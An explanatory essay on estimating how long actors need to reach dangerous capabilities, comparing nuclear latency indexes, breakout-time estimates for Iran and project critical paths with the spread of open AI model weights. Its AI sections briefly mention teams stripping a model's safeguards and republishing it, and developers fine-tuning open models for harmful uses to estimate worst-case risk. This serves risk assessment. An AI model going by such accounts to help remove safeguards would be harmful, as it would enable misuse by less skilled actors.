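# Measuring latent capability as AI model weights and training recipes spread

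## What latency means for a state and for someone holding an AI model

Nuclear latency is the time a state would need to build a nuclear weapon once it decided to, starting from the expertise and technology it already has (Sagan 2010, *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*). Several policy disputes depend on how long that is, including how fast Iran could make a weapon from its low-enriched uranium, and whether a world without nuclear weapons would be stable if disarmed states could rearm in five days rather than five years. The spread of AI models that anyone can download raises a similar question of how long governments, companies, criminal groups and individuals would each need to reach a dangerous capability they do not yet have.

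*Quantifying Nuclear Weapons Latency* (Sweeney, Slanker and colleagues, 2009) defines latency as the time a state would need to build a nuclear weapon, given its technology, its resources and the priority it gives the programme. Yet it also describes a state with a complete nuclear industry and a capable military as having a "high" degree of latency, meaning that the state needs little time. Because this usage can mislead, it is safer to treat latency strictly as a duration, so that a shorter latency means a state is closer to a weapon.

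### Know-how without the material

Small changes in wording can shift an estimate of latency by years. Mohamed ElBaradei (2004), in *'[V]erification and diplomacy, used in conjunction, can be effective'*, told the General Conference of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, which he then headed, that by some estimates 40 countries or more had the know-how to produce nuclear weapons. He said the world was relying mainly on these countries' good intentions "if they have the required fissile material".

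Fissile material is the part of a bomb whose atoms split in a chain reaction and release the energy. In practice it is highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is the isotope a weapon needs, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics*, so a state must raise that share by enrichment. Reactors produce plutonium, which a state must then separate from the spent fuel in heavily shielded plants. The same organisation's *How Do Nuclear Weapons Work?* describes enrichment as one of the central barriers to building a bomb. Analysts call the time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one weapon its breakout time.

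Reports soon left out the condition. The next day, The Seattle Times' *U.N. official says 40 nations capable of making nukes* (2004) quoted the sentences about know-how and good intentions but omitted the words between them. Sagan collected later cases. In 2005 Greenpeace announced, citing ElBaradei, that 35 to 40 countries could build atomic weapons "in several months". In 2007 the Austrian government changed "know-how" to "technical capability". Writers also dropped the condition from a 2006 remark, in which ElBaradei warned that another 20 or 30 states might come close to having a weapon unless the world found a multinational approach to producing nuclear fuel. Several repeated it as a description of the present.

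A statement about what countries knew became a statement about how long they would need, without anyone having to invent a fact, because people repeating it left out a required input. For most of the 40 countries, obtaining that input was the slow part. Sagan found the same fault in scholarly indexes of nuclear capability, many of which use easily observed proxies for quantities that nobody can measure directly.

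### Weights, recipes and computing power

An AI model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer, using a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training the model, which means running it on enormous numbers of examples and adjusting the weights along the way. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by a US government agency, distinguishes closed models from open-weight models. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets people send the model questions through a website or a programming interface. If the model is open-weight, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone can download, run and change them. The closed frontier consists of the most capable closed models.

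*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot withdraw them afterwards. By contrast, Sagan notes that a UN Security Council resolution asks nuclear suppliers to keep the right to demand their material and equipment back from a state that leaves the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A similar demand for downloaded weights would have no hope of success, because the holder can make unlimited copies.

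Someone who has the weights can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data or tasks. Fine-tuning is one part of post-training, which covers all training after the first large run on general data. NTIA judged that customising a model takes far less knowledge, money and computing than training one from scratch, and expected the gap to widen. Developers also increasingly get capability improvements from post-training, according to *AI Safety Report 2026*, heise online's news account of the main international scientific assessment of AI safety.

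A model's weights do not include its training recipe, the knowledge of data, methods and settings used to make them. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, stress that many "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code, without which nobody can reproduce the model from scratch. Someone with the weights but no recipe can still adapt the existing model. Building a new one takes a good recipe and enough computing power, meaning access to large numbers of specialised chips and the money to run them. Tse and colleagues observe that even running and fine-tuning the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise, and conclude that misuse of these models is a risk mainly from well-resourced actors.

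The comparison with nuclear weapons is limited because, as *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) notes, fission needs rare materials and complex infrastructure, while models spread cheaply once their weights are out. For a state seeking nuclear weapons, getting fissile material is usually the bottleneck, the necessary step that takes most of the time or stops most of those who try. Released model weights are easy to get, so the bottleneck for someone holding them is elsewhere. In a biological project, it may be laboratory skill or supplies. A purely digital project may have no physical bottleneck except chips.

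### What the file can do and what its holder can do

Latent capability and latency are easy to confuse. A model's latent capability is what people can get it to do with further training, tools or better prompting, beyond what the released version shows. An actor's latency is the time a person, group or state would need to reach a particular capability.

An AI model's latent capability is a property of its weights, so every copy has it, whoever holds that copy. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned them for harmful uses to estimate the worst case. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that this improved performance, especially in biology, but left the model on average below o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time. Tse and colleagues likewise recommend judging any open-weight release by what a well-resourced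 user could extract from the model, since its original safeguards may not last. A 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, took the same view. Its definition of a dangerous "dual-use" model, as reproduced by NTIA, included models that someone "could easily" alter to perform dangerously well.

Measured latent capability depends on how hard testers try to draw it out. This effort, called elicitation, includes fine-tuning, adding tools, improving prompts and using more computing power when the model runs. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) uses the term "capability overhang" for improvements after release that go well beyond what the first safety tests showed. A test result is therefore best read as a lower bound that better attempts may later raise.

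An actor's latency depends on much more than the model weights. If a chemistry student and a state laboratory download the same weights, they hold the same latent capability, but their latencies may differ by decades. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes six attributes for describing actors: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time horizon. The first five help to determine how long an attempt would take. It is better to compare the time horizon with that estimate, because an actor who will give up after six months poses little threat if the work takes three years.

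Actors also change one another's latency. Tse and colleagues sort the users of open models into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors, and argue that these groups matter most in combination. For example, a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the altered version. Ordinary users can then run it without special skill, so their latency falls even though they haven't learned or spent anything.

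The concept of latency still applies to someone who depends on others in this way. Sagan distinguishes latency from nuclear self-sufficiency, his term for how far a state could manage alone. He points out that no country, including the United States and the Soviet Union, has built the bomb without some outside help. Downloaded weights are the same kind of help, and a latency estimate should count them.

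*Exploring Nuclear Latency*, Pilat's summary of a 2014 workshop in Washington, reports that participants reached no consensus on whether corporations and other non-state actors could have a latent nuclear capability. There is less reason to doubt that non-state actors can have a latent AI capability, since companies and private individuals already hold model weights.

Sources disagree about how intent relates to latency. The workshop's participants agreed that latency alone shows nothing about a state's intentions, whereas *Nuclear Weapons Latency*, a later study that simulates the path to a weapon, includes motivations and intentions in its estimate. Measuring latency as the time from the decision to try resolves part of the disagreement, because whether an actor will ever make that decision becomes a separate question. How badly the actor wants the result still matters, because it governs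 effort. Sagan gives the example of Egypt in the 1960s, where Gamal Abdel Nasser started a nuclear weapons programme but gave it neither high priority nor a large budget, partly because its head was an ally of Nasser's chief rival. An inventory of Egypt's reactors and physicists would not have shown how little support the programme had.

### What a latency claim must specify

A usable claim about latent capability specifies the actor, the capability, the starting resources, the level of effort and the probability of success. Most claims leave out two or three of these.

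Work on AI is often vague about the actor. Zhang reviewed the published safety policies of twelve AI developers and found undefined labels such as "low-skilled" and "well-resourced". Some policies described no actor at all. Zhang cites a RAND Corporation report on the theft of model weights that describes one category of actor in enough detail for an evaluator to design a test: a single person, proficient in information security, with a few weeks, up to $10,000 and personal equipment.

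The choice of capability matters just as much, as estimates for Japan show. Outside observers often put the country six months to a year from nuclear weapons, while Sagan reports that an internal Japanese government study estimated three to five years. Both could be right, because the study used a different end point: a new breeder reactor, a larger reprocessing plant and the prototype of a warhead small enough for a missile. Specialists do not even agree on when a state has become a nuclear power. In *When Does a State Become a "Nuclear Weapon State"?*, Hymans argues against a shift among analysts from using the first nuclear test as the threshold to using the accumulation of a "significant quantity" of fissile material. This change of definition shortens every estimate without any change in the world.

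An estimate of latency needs to specify starting resources, which people left out when they repeated what ElBaradei said. It also needs to specify the level of effort, to distinguish a wartime crash programme from a slow peacetime hedge. Finally, it needs a probability, because some attempts fail for good and a time estimate based only on the successes will be too short.

A compact notation keeps these items together:

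T(actor, capability, resources)

T is the time from the decision to try until the actor reaches the capability. "Resources" covers what the actor has at the start, including any model weights, and what it will commit along the way, so the level of effort sits inside it. The notation is not a standard one; its nearest precedent is the definition by Sweeney and colleagues. T has no single value, since two equally equipped attempts can end differently. The probability of success within a period t is

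P(T(actor, capability, resources) ≤ t)

If the probability of success within time t is 0.1 for t = 12 months, one in ten attempts of that kind would succeed within a year. The time to success, T, is infinite for an attempt that never succeeds, so the mean of T is infinite if any share of attempts fails permanently, and the median is infinite if more than half do. A probability of success within a stated period is therefore usually more informative than an average time.

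### Latency and uplift

One of the policies in Zhang's survey comes close to a complete latency claim. In 2024 Magic, an AI developer, described a malicious actor with the skill of a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing and has a "substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure. The actor is someone with that level of skill, the capability is breaking critical infrastructure, the resources are the model and the $1 million, and t is three months. Magic was describing a danger it had in mind, not reporting a measurement. It gave no number for "substantial", and "breaking" could mean anything from an hour's outage to lasting damage. Still, a reader can tell what evidence would count for or against the claim.

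Uplift is a different quantity. It is the improvement in what people achieve with an AI model over what they achieve with a stated alternative, usually the internet alone. Zhang describes an experiment from March 2026 by Scale AI, SecureBio, the University of Oxford and UC Berkeley. Novices with access to several leading models answered biosecurity tasks about four times as accurately as novices who had only internet search. This is a large effect on task scores, but it doesn't show when anyone could gain a particular capability. A rise from 5 to 20 per cent correct and a rise from 20 to 80 per cent are both fourfold, but they leave people in very different positions. The scores also don't show whether the novices had a laboratory, money or the patience for a long project.

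A larger gain from a model also does not always mean a shorter latency. An expert team that could do the work anyway may have a short latency even if it gains almost nothing from the model. A novice may gain a great deal and still have an infinite latency because they lack a material that no model supplies.

The policy counterpart of uplift is marginal risk. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes broad agreement that the risk of releasing a model openly should be judged against existing alternatives, such as closed models or other technologies. In terms of latency, this means comparing T when the actor has only those alternatives with T when the actor also has the new weights. If a closed service already gives the actor the same help, the release barely shortens T, no matter how large the model's latent capability or its uplift over the internet.

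## Counting preconditions in nuclear studies

Most attempts to compare nuclear latency across many countries begin with a list of preconditions. A researcher lists what a weapons programme needs, such as uranium, electricity and chemists, finds statistics showing whether each country has them, and combines these into an index. Such an index can cover most of the world across decades, which makes it useful to political scientists who study why some states seek nuclear weapons. It doesn't include an estimate of how long a country would take to build a bomb, but readers still tend to take a high score to mean that a country is close to having one. The scores should therefore at least put countries in the right order.

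### Three indexes from one list

Stephen Meyer's *The Dynamics of Nuclear Proliferation* (1984) set the pattern with ten indicators, which Sagan lists as mining activity, uranium deposits, metallurgists, steel production, a construction workforce, chemical engineers, nitric acid production, electricity capacity, nuclear engineers and scientists, and specialists in explosives and electronics. Published statistics cover some of these directly, but they don't show whether a country's engineers are good enough to build a bomb, so Meyer used proxies for expertise. Meyer counted a country as having enough nuclear engineers if it had run a research reactor for three years, and enough explosives and electronics specialists if it manufactured cars, or if it assembled cars and also made radios and television sets. By these rules, 34 states had the latent capability to build nuclear weapons in 1982.

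Richard Stoll later extended the data and found 48 such states in 1992. Meyer had required a country to have uranium deposits, but Stoll assumed that any country could buy uranium. Sagan calls this change hidden, but McKinney (2019), in *Reactive Latency*, reports that Stoll made it because uranium was easy to buy on the world market from 1970 onwards. The rise from 34 to 48 does not show that 14 more countries had become capable, because the two totals are ten years apart and use different rules on uranium. Stoll's assumption also concerned the wrong material, unenriched uranium.

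Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke made the next revision for a 2007 study of why states start weapons programmes. The accompanying *Codebook and Data Notes for "Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation"* (2006) describes an index covering 192 countries up to 2002. Jo and Gartzke dropped three of the ten indicators as "too easily available to be thresholds". Sagan identifies these as mining, steel production and the construction workforce, but the codebook lists the mining workforce, cement production, and coal coking or petroleum distilling. They also changed the uranium rule again, so that a country passed if it had known deposits or had already produced uranium.

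Jo and Gartzke gave each of the seven remaining items one point and added them up:

score = x₁ + x₂ + … + x₇

Each x is 1 if the country has the item and 0 if it does not. The researchers used yes-or-no answers because they saw no clear way to decide how much of each resource was enough.

Adding up the items changed what the list meant. Meyer had checked whether a country met all ten demands, and Stoll called each of them a necessary condition for producing nuclear weapons, so a country missing even one would be disqualified. With a sum, a country can make up for a missing item with any other. For example, a car industry can compensate for having no uranium.

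Jo and Gartzke report that their index has a correlation of 0.987 with Meyer's and 0.910 with Stoll's, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. This is weak evidence that any of the three is right, because indexes built from nearly the same statistics will correlate strongly even if those statistics measure the wrong thing.

### Trinidad and Tobago above North Korea

Sagan tested the indexes against countries whose nuclear history is well known. In the Jo and Gartzke data for 2001, Trinidad and Tobago scores higher than North Korea. Sagan names the items that each country lacked, which implies that each had the remaining items.

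| Item | What counts as a yes | Trinidad and Tobago | North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium | Known deposits, or uranium already produced | No | Yes |
| Metallurgists | Production of crude steel or aluminium | Yes | Yes |
| Chemical engineers | Production of nitric or sulphuric acid | Yes | No |
| Nitric acid capacity | Production of nitric acid, or of sulphuric acid and nitrogen fertiliser | Yes | No |
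| Electricity | 200 megawatts of capacity, or an equivalent output | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear engineers and scientists | Three years of running a research reactor | No | Yes |
| Electronics and explosives specialists | Making or assembling motor vehicles, and making radios or televisions | Yes | No |
| **Score** | | **5** | **4** |

By 2001 outsiders knew that North Korea had separated plutonium from the fuel of its Yongbyon reactor. The country was also a major exporter of long-range missiles, so its score of zero for electronics and explosives is hard to believe. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Only two of the seven items concern anything nuclear. Trinidad and Tobago had neither, and earned all five of its points from ordinary industry.

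There were other such errors. Stoll's data had already classed North Korea as incapable in 1992, after the country had removed plutonium-bearing fuel from Yongbyon in three successive years. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in the 1980s, dismantled them in the 1990s and still held 450 to 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 2002. Yet the Jo and Gartzke data for 2001 place South Africa short of full capability and below Egypt, which had two research reactors.

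Part of the problem is double counting. Under the table's definitions, any country that makes nitric acid earns one point for that capacity and another for chemical engineers. North Korea and South Africa lost both points. If the two items counted as one, North Korea and Trinidad and Tobago would tie at four out of six, which would still be badly wrong. Meyer's longer list had more repetition, since it used crude steel as evidence of metallurgists, of steel production and, together with cement, of construction workers. Repetition does little harm when a country must pass every item, but adding up the items counts the same fact two or three times.

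Jo and Gartzke took their figures on metals and acids from the United Nations' statistical yearbooks. A government that withheld data on its chemical industry could therefore lose two points even if it had no shortage of chemists.

The more serious fault is that no item covers whether a country can enrich uranium or separate plutonium. For most states this is the bottleneck, and progress on other tasks cannot make up for lacking it. Suppose producing fissile material takes eight years, six other tasks take six months each, and a state can work on all seven at once. A state that has finished only the six short tasks is eight years from a weapon, while one that has finished only the long task is six months away. A count of completed tasks would nonetheless rank the first state higher, by 6 to 1.

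The older lists make some sense under Stoll's definition of latent capacity as having the resources for a "wholly indigenous" programme. A state that had to make everything itself would need steel, acid and electronics. Sagan, however, separates self-sufficiency from latency. An index of self-sufficiency might show which countries could eventually build a weapon alone, but it is a poor guide to which could build one soon.

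The choice of index affected arguments about policy. Hymans used Stoll's data to claim a "yawning gap" between the many states that could build the bomb and the few that had. Jo and Gartzke concluded that the spread of technology was overcoming the restraining effect of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They had no direct measure of the spread of nuclear knowledge, so they used the logarithm of the number of years since 1938, which is the same for every country in a given year and rises every year regardless of what countries learn or what treaties prevent. Sagan replies that once fissile material is taken into account, there are not dozens of states that could arm quickly and easily, and the case against the treaty loses much of its support. In *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation*, Montgomery and Sagan (2009) also include poor proxies among the five serious problems they find in the wider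 literature on why states seek nuclear weapons.

### Counting the plants themselves

*Almost Nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) introduced the Nuclear Latency dataset, which covers the bottleneck directly by listing all known plants for enriching uranium or separating plutonium from used reactor fuel (reprocessing). *Nuclear Latency Dataset* (Fuhrmann, 2016) gives details of 253 plants built between 1939 and 2012. Each entry records the country, the technical method, the size of the plant and the dates of its construction and operation. It also records whether the country built the plant in secret, had foreign help, used it for military purposes or placed it under international inspection.

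Acid production and car factories are no longer counted. Trinidad and Tobago, which had never run a research reactor, has no plants to list. Researchers can also choose their own threshold, such as counting only large plants or only those operating in a given year.

They do have to choose, because the list mixes very different facilities. The first entry is a laboratory-scale reprocessing facility at Ain Oussera in Algeria, which opened in 1992. McKinney quotes the International Atomic Energy Agency's definition of a laboratory operation as one that examines whether a process is applicable. A commercial plant runs the process on an industrial scale. If a single plant of any size makes a country latent, Algeria is in the same class as a country with a large enrichment industry. The list also includes an Argentine reprocessing plant with construction dates from 1978 to 1990 but no date of operation.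 Australia's centrifuge laboratory at Lucas Heights operated from 1972 to 1983, and it is hard to say how much of the skill gained there remained in the country twenty years later.

None of the dataset's 20 columns gives the amount of material a plant can make or how much the country has stored. South Africa's stock of highly enriched uranium would not show up in it, although a state with that much material could skip enrichment. The dataset also omits the work that follows production of fissile material, such as designing the weapon and making its other parts. A state that has mastered reprocessing but has no weapon designers therefore looks the same as one that also has a finished design. And the dataset can include only plants that outsiders know about, which is a problem because the states of most concern have the strongest reasons to hide theirs.

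### How many latent states went on to arm

Researchers can use counts of plants to study how often countries with this capacity have gone on to get nuclear weapons. *Hedging Our Bets* (Whitlark and Mehta, 2019) counts 32 states that have at some time been able to enrich uranium or reprocess plutonium, and ten that obtained nuclear weapons. McKinney counts 31 latent states using the Fuhrmann and Tkach data.

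All ten armed states are among the 32, so this criterion misses no known case, whereas the older indexes missed North Korea. But some of the ten built their plants to make bombs, so their latency was a stage of the weapons programme and gave no advance warning of it.

Ten of the 32 latent states, or 31 per cent, obtained weapons. This is not the chance that a latent state would succeed if it tried, because some of the 32 never had a weapons programme. Of the 22 that never obtained weapons, Whitlark and Mehta count 17 that had a weapons programme at some point and five that had only energy programmes (Belgium, Canada, the Czech Republic, the Netherlands and Spain). Leaving out those five raises the share that obtained weapons to ten out of 27, or 37 per cent.

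Bleek (2017) counts attempts differently, finding that 31 countries at least explored a weapons programme, 16 launched one and ten acquired deliverable weapons. The list of 31 is different from the list of latent states, despite the similar totals, because it includes countries for considering a programme rather than for what they had built. Of the states that launched a programme, 63 per cent succeeded. The same ten successes produce a rate of 31, 37 or 63 per cent, depending on what counts as an attempt.

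Only the last figure comes close to the probability that a country succeeds once it decides to try, and it has no time limit. It also counts every abandoned programme as a failure. Jo and Gartzke's codebook records that Sweden ended its programme in 1969 and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty the following year, and that South Korea ratified the treaty in 1975 after the United States promised to protect it. Neither case shows that the country was unable to build a bomb.

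Researchers disagree even about which countries attempted to build nuclear weapons. Jo and Gartzke code Egypt as never having had a weapons programme because it failed to acquire the large reactors needed to produce plutonium, but Sagan writes that Nasser started one. If researchers leave out countries whose plans failed for lack of capability, attempts will look more successful than they are.

### Inferring one hidden score

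Jo and Gartzke's index treats a steelworks and a research reactor as equally good evidence, and it treats every recorded yes or no as correct. Smith and Spaniel (2020), in *Introducing ν-CLEAR*, object to both assumptions. They instead treat a country's nuclear proficiency as a single hidden quantity and estimate it from observable indicators. Other researchers can use the estimates in their dataset, ν-CLEAR, while allowing for measurement error.

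The method, item response theory, is familiar from educational testing. An examiner cannot see a pupil's ability, only which questions the pupil answered correctly. Some questions are harder than others, and some are better at separating strong pupils from weak ones. In the nuclear case the countries take the place of the pupils, and indicators such as reactors or acid plants take the place of the questions. A common form of the model gives the probability that a country has a particular indicator as

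P(x = 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here x is 1 if the country has the indicator, and θ (theta) is the country's hidden proficiency. The indicator's difficulty, b, is the proficiency at which a country has an even chance of having it. Its discrimination, a, determines how steeply that chance rises as proficiency passes b. Rare indicators tend to have a high b. Researchers estimate θ, a and b together by finding the values that best fit the whole table of countries and indicators. The scale for θ is arbitrary, so researchers commonly set the average country at 0 and the standard deviation at 1.

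A small example with invented numbers shows how the weights arise. Let nitric acid production be a common indicator with a = 1 and b = −1, and let an enrichment plant be a rare one with a = 2 and b = 2. The formula then gives these probabilities:

| Indicator | Average country (θ = 0) | Highly proficient country (θ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Nitric acid production | 73% | 95% |
| Enrichment plant | 2% | 50% |

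Nitric acid production is 1.3 times as likely in a highly proficient country as in an average one, so a researcher learns little from finding it. An enrichment plant is about 28 times as likely, so finding one is much stronger evidence of proficiency.

Suppose country A makes nitric acid but has no enrichment plant, while country B has an enrichment plant but makes no nitric acid. A simple count gives both a score of 1. Suppose also that, before looking at the indicators, a researcher thinks each country has a one in 11 (9 per cent) chance of being highly proficient and is otherwise average. Under the model, the evidence lowers that chance to 6 per cent for country A and raises it to 33 per cent for country B.

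Country B comes out ahead because an enrichment plant separates proficient countries from average ones more sharply than an acid industry does. Rarity alone does not make an indicator count for more. If both indicators had a discrimination of 1, the two countries would come out exactly equal, because lacking something as common as an acid industry would count against Country B as much as having the rare plant counted in its favor.

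Two indicators can establish very little, as the 33 per cent shows. An additive index would give country B a whole number with no range, whereas a statistical estimate comes with one. When the ranges of two countries overlap widely, a researcher has no good reason to rank one above the other. A one-point difference, such as the one between Trinidad and Tobago and North Korea, might well fall within the uncertainty. Smith and Spaniel show what this means in practice by re-examining existing results with their own measure and accounting for measurement error.

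The example also shows why a long list of indicators can be less informative than it seems. Almost every highly proficient country makes nitric acid, so acid production cannot help rank these countries against each other. For a similar reason, Jo and Gartzke dropped the items that were too easy to obtain. Tests of AI models have the same weakness once every leading model passes them. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many such tests into one score, uses a related statistical approach.

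Better weights do not fully solve the problem that Sagan identified. In a model of this form, enough other indicators can still make up for the lack of an enrichment plant, because no single item is required. The discrimination values come from how indicators occur together across countries, which need not match their importance for building a bomb. North Korea had plutonium without much of the industry that usually goes with advanced technology. If many countries were like it, access to plutonium would count in the model as weaker evidence of general proficiency, although plutonium would be just as necessary for the weapon. The standard model also assumes that the indicators are independent once proficiency is known. Two acid items that overlap by definition break this assumption and make the estimate look more certain than it should.

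A proficiency score also has no unit of time. A country at θ = 2 is more proficient than one at θ = 1, but the scale does not show whether the difference amounts to six months or ten years. Sagan doubts that any general measure of nuclear latency is possible, because states starting from the same technical level are likely to take different lengths of time to build a weapon.

### Two checks for an index of AI actors

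An AI index built the way Meyer built his might count specialised chips, computer science graduates, spending on cloud computing and downloads of open-weight models. But if the capability were biological and the bottleneck were laboratory work, such an index could rank a university's computing department above a small team of experienced biologists with a good laboratory, repeating the Trinidad and Tobago error. The first check is therefore whether the index includes the bottleneck for the particular capability, and whether a low score on that item limits the total.

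Model weights are unlikely to be that item. Stoll was wrong to assume that everyone could buy the material for nuclear weapons, but almost everyone can get open-weight models, so having them cannot distinguish one actor from another. An index that gave many points for the ability to train a large model from scratch would make the opposite mistake to Stoll's, because it would measure self-sufficiency instead of latent capability.

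The second check is whether the index ranks known cases correctly, using only information from before the outcome. The cases must include actors who tried and failed, or the check can't reveal errors in how the index ranks them. Agreement with another AI index can't replace this check, since two faulty nuclear indexes had a correlation of 0.987. There are plenty of cases of model building, because developers publish what they release and when. Publicly documented attempts to misuse AI for a large-scale attack are much scarcer, so some evidence may have to come from controlled trials in which researchers can observe who succeeds.

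## Estimating the time from decision to weapon

An index of preconditions can at best rank countries correctly. A government deciding whether to negotiate, impose sanctions or bomb also wants to know how much time it has, and several groups of researchers have tried to estimate that directly. The simplest method is to calculate how fast a state could make enough material for one weapon. Other researchers map the whole project task by task, or use the time earlier programmes took. These methods all give estimates in weeks or years, but they differ in which events they count as the start and end of the period.

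### Breakout time as arithmetic

Breakout time covers the material alone. For a state that enriches uranium,

breakout time = enrichment work still needed / enrichment work done per month

The calculation measures enrichment work rather than kilograms of uranium because much of the work has already been done on partly enriched uranium. The Congressional Research Service briefing *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) therefore lists the inputs as the state's enrichment capacity, the size of its stock and how enriched that stock already is.

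These invented figures show how much a state can shorten its breakout time. Suppose it takes 120 units of work to make one weapon's worth of material from natural uranium, and the state's plants do 10 units a month. Breakout time is then 12 months. If the state first builds up a stock of partly enriched uranium, with 110 of the 120 units already done, breakout time falls to one month. If it also quadruples its capacity, it needs about a week.

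Iran followed a similar path. The 2015 nuclear deal capped its enrichment capacity and uranium stock so that its breakout time would stay at one year or more for at least ten years. The United States announced its withdrawal in 2018, and Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019. A State Department official put breakout time at as little as one week in March 2022, and the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated it at "probably less than one week" in May 2025.

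According to the Congressional Research Service, State Department officials expected that returning to the old limits would not bring back the full year, because Iran had by then learned to run more sophisticated centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. An agreement can remove machines and uranium from a country, but its engineers keep their experience, so part of the fall in latency is permanent.

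### The steps that breakout time leaves out

A state with enough material for a bomb must still build the warhead, mount it on a delivery system and, most critically, make the political decision to go ahead, according to the speaker in *US and Israel said Iran's nuclear weapons research was a reason for war* (2026), an interview from the British defence institute RUSI.

US officials estimate the technical part, which they call weaponisation, separately. When negotiators concluded the 2015 deal, the intelligence agencies thought weaponisation would take Iran a year, and a State Department official gave roughly the same figure in April 2022. A year later Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress that Iran would need "several months" to produce a weapon, without explaining his assumptions.

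The total depends on how far the two jobs can overlap. If b is the breakout time, w is the weaponisation time and T is the time to a first weapon, then

max(b, w) ≤ T ≤ b + w

T is at its lower limit when the state does everything in parallel, and at its upper limit when weaponisation waits for the material. The official figures give these results:

| | Breakout time | Weaponisation | Total in parallel | Total in sequence |
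|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under the 2015 deal | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year | 2 years |
| Spring 2022 | 1 week | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year and 1 week |

Breakout time fell by 98 per cent. The time to a weapon fell by about half at most, and if Iran could enrich uranium and build the weapon in parallel, as US intelligence assumed in 2015, it did not fall at all. The actual reduction was probably somewhere between these two estimates, because a state can work on a design early but cannot finish the metal parts before it has the metal.

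The Congressional Research Service concludes that breakout does not accurately measure Iran's weapons capability, partly because the one-year figure assumed that Iran would use its declared plants, whereas the US government long thought it more likely to use secret ones. Officials still found the figure useful as an unclassified proxy that negotiators could bargain over, and one admitted that it helped in "selling" the deal politically. Jon Wolfsthal, who worked on the National Security Council under President Obama, wrote that the year was meant to leave enough time for an international response. That is a reasonable use of a narrow measure, but a breakout time of "one week" misleads anyone who takes it as the time needed to build a bomb.

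### Iran since June 2025

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites and destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants then known to be operating. Before the attack, US intelligence agencies thought Iran could enrich the material and build a bomb in about three to six months, according to the Miami Herald's *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say*, a Reuters story from May 2026. The Arms Control Association, a US research and advocacy group, says Iran could at that time have produced material for several bombs within a week and probably built warheads within six months. After the strikes, the intelligence estimate rose to between nine months and a year.

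The strikes cut Iran's enrichment rate, perhaps to zero, but left its stock of uranium, already enriched most of the way to weapons grade, largely intact. The breakout formula divides by the enrichment rate, so it gives no useful answer if that rate is zero. The estimate now depends on how long Iran would need to restart some enrichment, in a repaired plant or a hidden one.

A second, longer war began in February 2026, and after two months the US estimate was the same as the previous summer's. Reuters' sources said this was partly because American attacks had concentrated on Iran's conventional forces, leadership and arms industry. Brewer, a former US intelligence analyst who led assessments of the Iranian programme, added that the nuclear material was probably in deep sites that US munitions cannot reach. In August, experts quoted in ynet's *Five Months of War Did Not Stop Iran's Nuclear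 Programme* (2026), an Israeli news report in Hebrew, still thought Iran could build a bomb in less than a year.

All of these figures have become harder to trust, because outsiders now have to guess at both parts of the formula. Inspectors have not seen the stock since June 2025. *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb while inspectors are kept out?* (Stephen N R, 2026) gives the stock's last estimated size as 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, enough for as many as ten bombs after further enrichment, and finds no verified evidence that Iran has moved towards a weapon since. Iran had also declared another enrichment plant the day before the bombing began. By November 2026 the International Atomic Energy Agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report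 says* (2026).

Estimates of the time needed for weaponisation are no more certain. Israel has killed many of Iran's leading nuclear scientists. David Albright, a former inspector, told Reuters that their deaths made it much less certain that an Iranian bomb would work as intended. He said "knowledge can't be bombed, but know-how certainly can be destroyed."

### The longest chain of tasks

*Anatomy of a Project to Produce a First Nuclear Weapon* (Harney, Brown and colleagues, 2006) treats a weapons programme as an industrial project, rather than as the single production line assumed in breakout time. It applies the planning methods a construction firm would use for a bridge to the work from refined uranium ore to final assembly, and estimates the time, labour, energy and money needed for each task under normal and expedited conditions. According to Sagan's chapter, the project has 196 tasks,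 and a state would need about 338 weeks, or six and a half years, to produce six weapons under normal conditions. A crash programme would take 260 weeks, just under five years. A state that already had a prototype enrichment plant would still need 216 weeks for its first weapon.

These totals are far shorter than the sum of 196 durations, because many tasks can run side by side. A task can start only when the tasks it depends on have finished, so its earliest finish is

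finish(task) = duration(task) + the latest finish among the tasks it depends on

Applying this rule to each task in order gives the earliest date the whole project can finish. The project takes at least as long as its longest chain of dependent tasks, which planners call the critical path, and that length sets the earliest finish date.

A hypothetical project has four tasks. Making the material takes 36 months. Design takes 12 months, and making the other parts takes another 10 once the design is ready. Assembly takes 4 months and needs both the material and the parts. The tasks add up to 62 months, but the project takes 40 (36 for the material and 4 for assembly), because the design and the other parts are finished while the material is being made. An AI model that sped up only the design would therefore not shorten the project.

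Halving the time for the material, from 36 months to 18, shortens the project by only 14 months. The design and the parts take 22 months, so they become the longest chain, and the project takes 26 months. Extra money helps only where it shortens the longest chain, and each reduction brings another chain closer to being the longest. This helps to explain why crash effort shortens Harney and colleagues' project by only 23 per cent.

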